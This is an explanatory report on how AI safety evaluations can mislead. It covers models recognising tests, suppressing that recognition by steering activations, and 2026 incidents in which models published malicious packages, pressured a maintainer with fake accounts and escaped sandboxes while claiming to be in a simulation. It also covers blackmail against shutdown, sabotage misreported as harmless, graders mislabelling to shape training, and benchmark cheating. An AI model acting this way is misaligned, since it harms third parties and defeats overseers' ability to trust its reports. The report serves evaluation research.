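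An automated grader flagged a few runs as sabotage, but human reviewers checked a sample of these and judged them all false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often openly refused to do the safety research, so they had fewer chances to sabotage it in secret than the number of runs suggests.

The institute built its simulation on Petri, the automated auditor that Anthropic used in its saboteur trial. The unmodified Petri sometimes made up suspiciously convenient tools or returned obviously fake results. Souly and colleagues therefore studied the requests that Claude Code, a coding assistant, sends to Anthropic's servers, and copied its tools and way of working. When Sonnet 4.5 compared runs from the original and modified versions of Petri, it picked the original as more test-like 74% of the time.

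Clues that give a test away can come from the environment, such as a fake-looking file, or from the task itself. To separate these, the researchers compared three sets of records:

- real sessions in which the institute's staff used Claude Code
- simulated sessions with tasks taken from the real ones
- simulated sessions with the sabotage scenarios

The real sessions and their simulated copies had the same tasks, so any clue had to come mostly from the environment. When models were asked to pick the simulated session from a pair, the best one was right 62% of the time and most did worse than guessing, so the simulated environment was fairly convincing. But the models could reliably tell the sabotage scenarios from real sessions, often because the scenarios involved more sensitive work and higher stakes.

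Improving the simulated files and tools will not remove that clue. Souly and colleagues point out that this may not matter if the model meets the same sensitive tasks in real use, because those tasks should make it just as suspicious there. This argument is good for rare tasks but weaker for a model that does safety research every day, since it might come to treat such tasks as ordinary work.

Across all the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test unprompted in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned first and 26.5% when it didn't. For Opus 4.5, the figures were 17.1% and 12.7%. Yet when asked, Opus 4.5 was as good as Sonnet 4.5 at recognising tests, or slightly better. A developer who saw only the unprompted remarks might have thought the newer model was worse at recognising tests. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute couldn't read its reasoning.

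These rates also depend on how evaluators count. When a model refuses or mentions a test, Petri can return to an earlier point and try another approach, so one run may have several branches. Suppose a model mentions a test in the first two branches of a run but not in the third. The run counts as 0 if evaluators look only at the last branch, 1 if they look for a mention in any branch, and two-thirds if they average the branches, as in the percentages above. The last branch shows how well the set-up can avoid suspicion, though the auditor may have stopped there because it missed a mention. Counting a mention in any branch shows how often suspicion arises at all.

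### Later results on sabotage

UK AISI has since expanded the tests to 297 scenarios and run them on pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no spontaneous sabotage by any of the four models. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused, so they had more opportunities for sabotage than the earlier models.

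In a new kind of test, the institute started each model partway through a task. Another model had written the earlier reasoning and actions, which were the start of an act of sabotage. The model being tested could either expose and correct the problem or continue the sabotage.

| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% |

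When Mythos Preview continued sabotage that the earlier reasoning had openly discussed, it presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases, even though its own reasoning showed otherwise. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did this in 5% to 8% of cases. UK AISI doesn't know the cause.

A model in real use may rarely inherit half-finished sabotage, so this test gives only indirect evidence about whether a model would start sabotage itself. But models can clearly fail this test, whereas none of these models has ever failed the spontaneous version. Opus 4.7's zero here is therefore more informative than another zero on the spontaneous test. Opus 4.7 may still have behaved well because it recognised the test, since all four models could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real use when asked.

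### Suppressing the recognition

A more direct way to learn whether recognition affects behaviour is to try to remove it. Researchers record a model's internal activity on texts that it treats as tests and on similar texts that it treats as real. The average difference between the two gives a pattern, *v*, that goes with recognition. During the evaluation, they subtract some of that pattern from the model's internal activity, *h*:

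*h*(altered) = *h* − *αv*

A larger *α* makes the suppression stronger. If the altered model misbehaves more, recognition may have been restraining it.

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at recognising tests. In the model's September 2025 system card, Anthropic reported that suppressing this recognition made the model behave somewhat worse in some tests, though it still misbehaved less than comparable earlier models. Recognition therefore seems to have accounted for part of the model's good behaviour, but not for all of its improvement over earlier models.

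Any change to a model's internal activity may also disturb its behaviour for reasons unrelated to recognition. Anthropic has therefore used random patterns as a control. It helps if the random pattern is as large as the real one, but equal size may not be enough, because a random pattern can do less damage to a model's abilities than a meaningful one. A stricter control uses an unrelated pattern, adjusted until it lowers the model's scores on ordinary tasks by the same amount. These invented results show why the choice matters:

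| Version of the model | Misbehaved (of 400 runs) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4 (1%) |
| Recognition suppressed | 24 (6%) |
| Random pattern of equal size | 4 (1%) |
| Unrelated pattern with equal loss of ability | 20 (5%) |

With only the random control, researchers would conclude that suppressing recognition raised the rate of misbehaviour by five percentage points. The unrelated pattern suggests that most of that rise came from damage to the model, and the remaining one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

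Damage can also lower the misbehaviour rate. Subtle sabotage takes skill, and a damaged model may no longer manage it. This loss of ability could cancel out the effect of removing the model's recognition of the test, so the misbehaviour rate would stay the same.

If suppressing the model's recognition of the test doesn't change its behaviour, researchers should check that the suppression worked by asking the altered model whether the scenario is a test. If it says yes as often as before, the suppression failed, and the result can't show whether recognising the test affects behaviour. Researchers should also confirm that the altered model can still do the task and that there were enough runs to detect a small rise in misbehaviour.

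The best check is to repeat the experiment on a model that researchers have trained to misbehave only when it doesn't suspect a test. If suppressing test recognition makes that model misbehave, a null result on the model under test becomes much more convincing. The null result still applies only to the scenarios in the trial and to the kind of recognition that the suppressed pattern captures.

Some researchers doubt that even well-controlled experiments can reveal much about the most capable models, because the altered model is always less capable than the original. Others reply that if the lost capability is smaller than the gap between model generations, the result should still be close to the original's behaviour. This assumes that misbehaviour grows gradually with capability, which would not hold for a model that starts to misbehave only once it is capable enough to avoid being caught.

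### When the simulation was real

In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents of the reverse mistake, in which its models attacked real systems during what they had been told was a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. The instructions said there was no internet access, but an error in the set-up had left it open.

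Three of the models treated the evidence differently. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security firm's live database. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded it was a replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, although it usually carried on when Anthropic replayed the run. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack.

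In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September, it regretted making such a strong claim about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had written.

One reason was that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence when shown it out of context. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result its tools had returned during the incident, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly made that judgement only three times, or for about 1% of its actions.

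Anthropic also edited the record of the incident at various points and let Mythos 5 continue from there. One edit added cues that the internet was real, at the point where the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of replays, roughly as often as without the cues.

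Simpler interventions did change the model's behaviour. When Anthropic added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to attack only the named systems stopped it 90% of the time when it was the latest message, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

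So the model's stated belief poorly predicted what it would do. Vague evidence changed what it wrote much more than how it acted, and a few turns of its own activity could outweigh a clear instruction. But most replays began partway through a run, so the model may have been continuing what it had already started doing.

Anthropic's audit before release had not warned of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tested the model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality, so its tests had given the model no opportunity to fail in this way.

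In a separate incident at the UK institute in July 2026, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

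Järviniemi and colleagues recreated that attack in a simulation. Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary, and the team edited this summary to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, when asked about the attack, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that it would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16 edits, it attacked in every replay. When the team added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 replays.

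Anthropic's own replays gave a similar result. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 stopped unprompted in 2% of continuations from the middle or later stages of the attack, and in 5% when researchers added evidence that the developers were real. According to the article, the institute also cautioned that the model's reasoning may have caused the attack or only justified one already under way.

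### Two suspicions with opposite effects

A test could overstate how often a model would do harm in real use if the model attacks its targets because it believes they are simulated. It could also understate that rate if the model holds back because it believes its alignment is being tested. Evaluators therefore need to count these two beliefs separately.

Bad behaviour can be hard to interpret when a model recognises the test, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows. In the institute's 100 scenarios, it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly stated that the results from its tools were fabricated. The attacks may therefore be weaker evidence of how it behaves when it believes the consequences are real, although they still broke the rules of the exercise.

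Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of a failure even if the model says it is in a simulation. The incidents support this recommendation, because Mythos 5 also said it was in a simulation while it was acting on the real internet. An evaluator who excused every run containing that statement would have excused the runs that turned out to be real. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have made this mistake, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

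### Why newer models did better

Anthropic and the institute agree that newer Claude models misbehave less in these situations than Mythos 5. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The institute's 100 scenarios showed a larger fall:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
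|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it met or expected practical obstacles. Its score may reflect inability, and it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5's stated reasons were mostly about scope or harm, which is more reassuring if it would reason the same way outside a test.

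The two organisations differ over what explains the newer Claude models' results. In September, Anthropic hypothesised that changes to its training had reduced *biased reasoning*, its term for interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It had found less biased reasoning in newer models, and adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it further on an evaluation kept out of training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested in October that better alignment training may also have contributed to the results in the institute's incident.

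Järviniemi and colleagues write that they "cannot confidently attribute" the decrease to better alignment. The newer Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, both in their reasoning and when asked. After reading transcripts, the researchers think this suspicion may partly explain Opus 5.5's improvement, because models that suspected a test generally didn't attack.

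The disagreement is fairly narrow. Anthropic offers training as a possible explanation and is cautious about its simulated results, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. The institute doesn't claim that training had no effect. Anthropic's training experiment supports its view, but it measured biased reasoning, not attacks, and a model might recognise that evaluation too.

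A little arithmetic shows how much recognition would have to explain. Suppose that a model never attacks when it recognises an alignment test, and otherwise attacks at a rate *m*. If it recognises the test in a share *s* of runs, the evaluators will see an attack rate of:

observed rate = (1 − *s*) × *m*

If Opus 5 were as likely to attack as Mythos 5 when it didn't recognise the test, *m* would be about 60%. Opus 5 would then have to recognise the test in about 98% of runs to bring the observed attack rate down to 1%, and Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise it in 99.5%. Recognition could therefore explain the whole fall only if it happened in almost every run. But if training had already cut *m* to 10%, recognition in 90% of runs would explain the rest of Opus 5's fall.

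Unprompted remarks about being tested can't settle whether a model behaves well because it recognises the test, since it may recognise the test without mentioning it. Comparing attack rates between runs with and without such remarks has the same flaw, since the model may have recognised the test in runs where it made no remark. A model that refuses at once may also have fewer chances to mention a test than one that spends hours on an attack.

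A better experiment would run the institute's scenarios on Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 with recognition suppressed, and again with a control change that damaged the models equally but left recognition intact. The scenarios do give models an opportunity to attack, since Mythos 5 attacked in most of them. If the newer models' attack rates rose towards 60% with recognition suppressed but stayed low with the control, recognition would be the better explanation for their good behaviour. If the rates stayed near zero in both, and the models with recognition suppressed could no longer identify the test when asked, the case that training explains the behaviour would be much stronger.

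## Check whether the test has leaked or been trained for

A model doesn't need to recognise a test to pass it for the wrong reason. It may have learned the answers in training, or its developer may have tried many versions and released one that passed. A test can lose its force in four ways:

| What happened | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Test items entered the training data | The model does better on published items than on new ones of equal difficulty | Write new items and compare the scores |
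| The developer trained the model on similar scenarios | This test improves, but other tests of the same behaviour don't | Ask what the training contained, and try scenarios with a different setting and a different kind of harm |
| The developer kept a version because it passed | Several earlier versions failed | Ask how many versions took the test, and give the final one a fresh test |
| Answers or scoring files were within the model's reach | The transcript shows the agent finding the answer instead of working it out | Read the transcripts of passing runs, and have an agent try to cheat |

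### Leaked items and familiar patterns

Leaked items can raise a score considerably. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a small model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples averaged 42.5% on six mathematics and science benchmarks. Another copy, trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus the benchmarks repeated three times, averaged 53.3%. Training on 1.2 million ordinary examples gave 61.2%, so the leak produced more than half the gain that came from using 80 times as many ordinary examples.

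The usual defence is to keep the test private, but *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that this stops only one of five kinds of leak. In the other four, the model has read the documents used to write the questions, already knows the outcome of an event it is asked to predict, gets new questions that follow a familiar pattern, or finds the answers during the test. To check for familiar patterns, the paper suggests choosing in advance some changes that shouldn't affect the difficulty, such as new names and numbers, and reporting the score with and without them.

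Prior knowledge should count as contamination only if it lets the model earn the score without the ability the test is supposed to measure. A model that has memorised a published hacking technique may not be good at discovering new ones. But it can still help an attacker use the published one, so a test of whether it can give that help should give credit for the memorised answer.

Refusal tests can have familiar patterns too. *The AI safety illusion* (Golchin, 2026) found that many requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, another widely used set of harmful requests, contain words that make the bad intent obvious. Models gave harmful and practical answers to the original requests about 5% of the time on AdvBench and 14% on HarmBench. On versions with the same purpose but without the alarming wording, the rates were about 87% and 80%.

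A high refusal rate on these sets is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse a harmful request phrased calmly. Many of the requests are also near copies of one another. In AdvBench, over 70% of requests scored above 0.9 for similarity, so the set contains far fewer independent tests than requests.

Because the effect appeared in every model tested, Golchin infers that developers' own safety training and internal tests rely too heavily on the same cues. This is plausible, but models might have learned to associate these words with refusal in some other way. A language model graded the answers, and rewording a request can remove its harmful intent, as it often did in the study by Moshood and colleagues. Studies like this therefore need people to check a sample of both the requests and the answers.

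### Training on scenarios like the test

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which a model with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* says that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so 0% of the time.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, shows why a result of zero can be hard to interpret. The researchers generated tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the unethical option. They then measured its average rate of misbehaviour in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

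| Training added to Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same, with responses that discuss the model's values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that material | About 1% |

However, training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. They got equally good test results by training on a much smaller set of conversations, quite unlike the tests, in which the model advised a user who faced a dilemma. The model trained on these conversations also did better on an older version of the audit.

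Anthropic used the similar dilemmas to train only two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which scored zero. Sonnet 4.5's low score is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than Opus 4.5's. For newer models, the training data may include descriptions of the blackmail test. The experiments avoided this problem by using models whose initial training was before Anthropic published the test.

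Training on material unlike the test doesn't always help either. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about AIs that behave well or badly, and the two kinds of document led to similar scores on more realistic tests. So a developer has to measure whether an improvement carries over to other situations.

### Keeping the version that passes

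In 2025, a critic read Anthropic's safety document for the Claude 4 models as describing a process in which the company ran the same evaluations on many checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different stages of training), used the results to guide training, and stopped when the results were good enough. A model released this way is bound to pass, whatever its real tendencies. The critic said an unsafe model could get through if it recognised the tests and hid its goals, or if it misbehaved only outside the tested cases, either because it had in effect learned those cases as exceptions or by luck.

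Several people who had worked on the assessment replied that this was not how they had tested Claude 4. They said they had not worked very hard to make the model pass the alignment tests. The tests also included open-ended probing that changed during the testing. They had also examined early checkpoints, where they thought a deceptive model would probably have slipped up. But one accepted that repeating the process until the best testers find nothing would raise many of the same problems, and another said they had not deliberately set any evaluation aside until the end.

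Suppose that an unsafe checkpoint passes an evaluation one time in five. If the developer tests ten unsafe checkpoints and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

If an evaluation catches 80% of unsafe checkpoints, a developer testing ten unsafe ones would therefore have an 89% chance of finding one that passes. Suppose the model had a 20% chance of being unsafe before testing, and that safe checkpoints pass 95% of the time. A pass on a single test would lower the chance that the model is unsafe to 5%. If the ten checkpoints are either all safe or all unsafe, and the reader learns only that at least one passed, that chance is still about 18%.

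The 89% figure holds only if each unsafe checkpoint has an independent chance of passing. If the evaluation catches a particular fault every time, testing ten checkpoints with that fault is no more likely to produce a pass than testing one.

The result also changes if the checkpoints don't share a fault. The forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* imagines a developer who throws away each model that fails and trains a new one by another method. If each new model has its own independent chance of being safe, the first to pass is a random draw from all the models that would pass, so the usual calculation applies. In the example above, that model has a 5% chance of being unsafe, however many models failed before it.

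The post contrasts discarding models that fail the test with training a model directly to pass it. In its example, only 10% of models are aligned, and the test is right 90% of the time for both aligned and misaligned models. If developers discard models until one passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. Training a model to pass probably leaves the chance near 10%, because the post assumes that a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass.

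Real development falls between these cases. Successive checkpoints come from the same training run, and developers use each failure to decide what to change. A commenter on the post also expected different training methods to succeed or fail together. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog acknowledges that relying on the same tests repeatedly creates selection pressure that undermines them. Readers therefore need to know how many checkpoints took the test, how closely related they were, and what the developer changed after each failure.

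### Tests that nobody trains or selects on

The remedy is to keep some tests out of both training and selection. A reply to the forum post *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure alignment.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, give a practical example. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. The researchers divided the tests into three groups:

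- The agents tried to raise the scores on three to five benchmarks for each kind of misbehaviour, without seeing the test questions.
- The researchers used another benchmark, which they never mentioned to the agents, to choose among the leading methods.
- They ran the automated auditor Petri on the chosen method and made no selection based on the results.

For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods also did better in almost all of the Petri audits. But when the agents worked on only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

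The third group matters because the best score out of many is usually too high. Chen and colleagues note that each winning method was the best of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about two points, the highest score would typically be about five points above the true value. A fresh test of the winner removes this bias.

If a model fails a held-out test, the developer will want to fix the failure. A later pass on the same test is then weaker evidence, because the first result guided the fix. The developer could prepare several sets of scenarios and use a new one for each final check. An outside evaluator could also keep the sets and report only whether the model passed.

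### New scenarios for models that passed the old ones

Anthropic's results on the blackmail test had improved greatly by the summer of 2026. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six developers for failures in other simulated situations. It did not repeat the blackmail test, but it is a useful check on whether good results on that test extend to new scenarios.

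In the first scenario, the model objects to an experiment at an AI company, but its managers decide to go ahead. In the second, the founder of a failing company asks for help that would hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. In the third, the model finds evidence that its company is publishing a misleading safety result. Lynch and colleagues ran each model 20 times in each scenario and used GPT-5.5 to grade the transcripts. Twelve models took part in all three:

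| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Openly interfered without permission | Falsified company records | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 | 17 | 1 |
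| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

Every model did something harmful or unauthorised in at least one scenario. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro altered the experiment so that it had no effect, then reported success and admitted the change only when asked directly. The leak column also leaves out some troubling behaviour. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't send its evidence outside the company, so it gave the evidence to a frightened employee and helped her word a public question about it.

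The Claude models' scores of zero on blackmail therefore did not mean they would stay within their authority elsewhere. But the table doesn't rank the models fairly, because the researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted them against particular models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the sabotage scenario. Even a model that fails about 14% of the time has a 5% chance of showing no failures in 20 runs. The study also didn't include Opus 4 or other older Claude models, so it can't show whether the training behind the better blackmail results reduced these failures too.

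The fourth scenario tested models as graders. Lynch and colleagues showed them 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether Sonnet had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". The prompt said that developers would use transcripts with that label to train future models not to refuse in this way. Five Claude models made 90 attempts each and gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of them. The rates for four models from other developers were 1% to 14%, though the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models often defend.

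When the prompt said that developers would train against the "compliant" label instead, the error rate of Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74% to 3%. Stricter instructions and an option to decline each reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. A model may change its labels if its prompt says developers will train on them, which is another reason to keep some tests out of training. When training needs such labels, evaluators can leave the labels' purpose out of the grader's prompt and compare a sample with human labels.

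### Answers and scoring files within reach

An agent with a computer may be able to find the answers or interfere with the scoring. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, an automated tool that looks for ways to score highly on a benchmark without doing the tasks. They tried it on ten popular agent benchmarks, covering areas such as programming and web use. BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. It also found 219 flaws, which fall into eight classes:

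| Class of flaw | Benchmarks where it was a main weakness (of 10) |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | 4 |
| The grader trusts results that the agent can alter | 4 |
| The agent can reach the answers | 2 |
| The grader runs code or other input from the agent | 2 |
| The grader matches words too loosely | 1 |
| The scoring rules leave gaps | 1 |
| The agent's output can manipulate a language-model grader | 0 |
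| The agent has more permissions than it needs | 0 |

Some benchmarks had two main weaknesses, so the counts add up to more than ten. One flaw in the basic design could expose every task, while many other flaws affected only one task.

After one round of repairs, BenchJack's original methods almost always stopped working. But when the researchers ran it again, it found new ones, and the share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds, that share was below 10% on those four, and zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. Where the agent and grader ran in the same process, patches were easy to get around, and the benchmark needed a new design.

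BenchJack shows what an agent could exploit, but doesn't show whether ordinary agents do so. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, September 2026) examines 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. It calls a pass *unearned* if the agent did not show the intended ability. An unearned pass is also a *violation* if the transcript shows that the agent knowingly used a shortcut or misrepresented its work in a way that mattered for the grade. In the other unearned passes, the grader simply accepted poor work.

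The largest changes were on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming on real software projects. Many violations involved finding the correct solution in a project's stored history.

| Model | Passed tasks with a violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 (24%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 49 (73%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 (11%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 of 104 (2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 (68%) |
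| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 (0%) |

Luo and colleagues don't attribute the latest falls to better alignment, because the set-ups differed and the newest models may have had less access to the answers. The highest rate they report on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, is 13%. Language models judged the runs, and their verdicts matched those of two human reviewers in all 31 cases where the reviewers agreed. The reviewers disagreed about another eight, so the line between a legitimate and an unearned pass is less certain.

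Three trial repairs showed why it isn't enough to check that an old shortcut no longer works. In one task, the repair removed the solution from the project's history but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere. The old shortcut failed, but one of seven fresh attempts found the other copy. The researchers then removed that copy too, and in a further trial no agent reached the protected material.

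Repairs can also make a task much harder. Three models had passed a robot-modelling task by downloading an existing description of the robot. After the researchers blocked internet access, only one of nine fresh attempts passed. That success showed that an agent could still solve the task honestly. If every attempt had failed, nobody could have told whether the repair had made the task impossible.

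Evaluators can add a *canary*, a random hidden value that an honest agent has no reason to see. If the canary appears in an agent's work, the agent has accessed something it shouldn't have. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) recommends canaries and also suggests funding a deliberate attempt to cheat, for example with a budget of $10,000. If the cheating agent fails and honest agents can do the tasks for less than that budget, the scores are more likely to reflect real ability.

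A benchmark with no known leaks can still leak during a run, since another agent may have more tools or find a new way to reach the answers. Angulo and colleagues therefore recommend checking each run and recording the result of the check with the score. Transcripts are usually enough for this, but not if the agent can change them. In July 2026, models taking a hacking test escaped their restricted environment and broke into outside systems, and investigators found that the transcripts had been altered. Evaluators therefore need a separate record that the agent cannot reach.

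### Which faults give false assurance

Most of the faults in this section raise scores on tests of ability. An inflated score on a test of dangerous ability makes the model look more dangerous than it is, while an inflated score on a test of conduct or refusal makes it look safer.

| Fault | Test of useful ability | Test of dangerous ability | Test of conduct or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked items or answers | Score too high | False alarm | False assurance |
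| Training on similar scenarios | Score too high | False assurance if the model learned to refuse, otherwise a possible false alarm | False assurance |
| Keeping the checkpoint with the result the developer wants | Score too high | False assurance | False assurance |
| Answers or scoring files within reach | Score too high | False alarm | False assurance if the agent can change what the grader sees |
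| A defect that rejects correct work | Score too low | False assurance | False alarm |

A false alarm usually does less harm than false assurance, but evaluators shouldn't dismiss a high score on a hacking test as a false alarm just because the agent cheated. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that cheating on a security test can use the ability the test is meant to measure. An agent that cheats by breaking through the test's own defences has shown that it can breach them, even though it hasn't solved the assigned task.

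Someone looking only for cheating would miss the problem in the last row of the table. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to compare each task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific data tasks that experts had already reviewed several times, they found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed. One task's instructions named the wrong data file. Another task required chemical formulas in a standard notation, but its grader looked for drug names.

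Tu and colleagues also checked 50 complex biology tasks from another benchmark with five models for under $15. This kind of check is therefore cheap enough to run before every major evaluation of dangerous capabilities.

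## Judge a published claim that a model is safe

A developer that calls a model safe usually relies on many tests, along with arguments about how it trained the model and what the model could do if it misbehaved. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 contains such an argument about *misalignment*, meaning goals or behaviour that differ from what the developer intends. It mainly covers Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2, as of 15 July 2026.

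Anthropic considered eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as doing poor safety research on purpose, hiding a backdoor in code for a later model to use, or copying itself to computers outside the company. The company rated the overall risk "low". Its reports on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 had called the risk from sabotage "very low but not negligible". SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

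### The argument in the August report

Anthropic sorts misalignment by whether the company already knows about it, and by whether it is *pervasive* (present across many kinds of task) or *context-dependent* (present only in certain situations). The risk from each kind depends on how likely it is to exist, how much harm it would do, and how likely the company is to prevent that harm. The argument has eight claims:

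| Claim | What Anthropic argues |
|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low |
| 5 | The company would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment |
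| 6 | It is somewhat likely to prevent one from unknown pervasive misalignment |
| 7 | The eight pathways cover the threats well enough |
| 8 | The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low |

Claim 3 matters a lot because Anthropic is much less confident that it could contain a model with this kind of misalignment. If "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, both invented numbers, there is a 0.8% chance that a model is severely misaligned and the company fails to stop it. If the 2% should have been 20%, that chance would be 8%.

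Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four lines of evidence:

| Evidence | How likely it makes severe pervasive misalignment, in Anthropic's words |
|---|---|
| Earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no sign of it | Unlikely |
| Researchers could produce it on purpose, but the misbehaviour was not subtle | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training of these models probably didn't produce it without visible signs | Somewhat unlikely |
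| The alignment assessment did not find it | Unlikely |

Anthropic argues that it has stress-tested its alignment assessment, the audit it runs on a model, that a model recognizing the test is unlikely to spoil the result, that it probably hasn't trained the models to fit the audit, and that the audit gives misalignment many chances to appear. Any pass depends on conditions close to these. The overt-saboteur trial supports only part of this argument, because the saboteurs weren't trained to hide and the audit caught all three only because a person read the transcripts.

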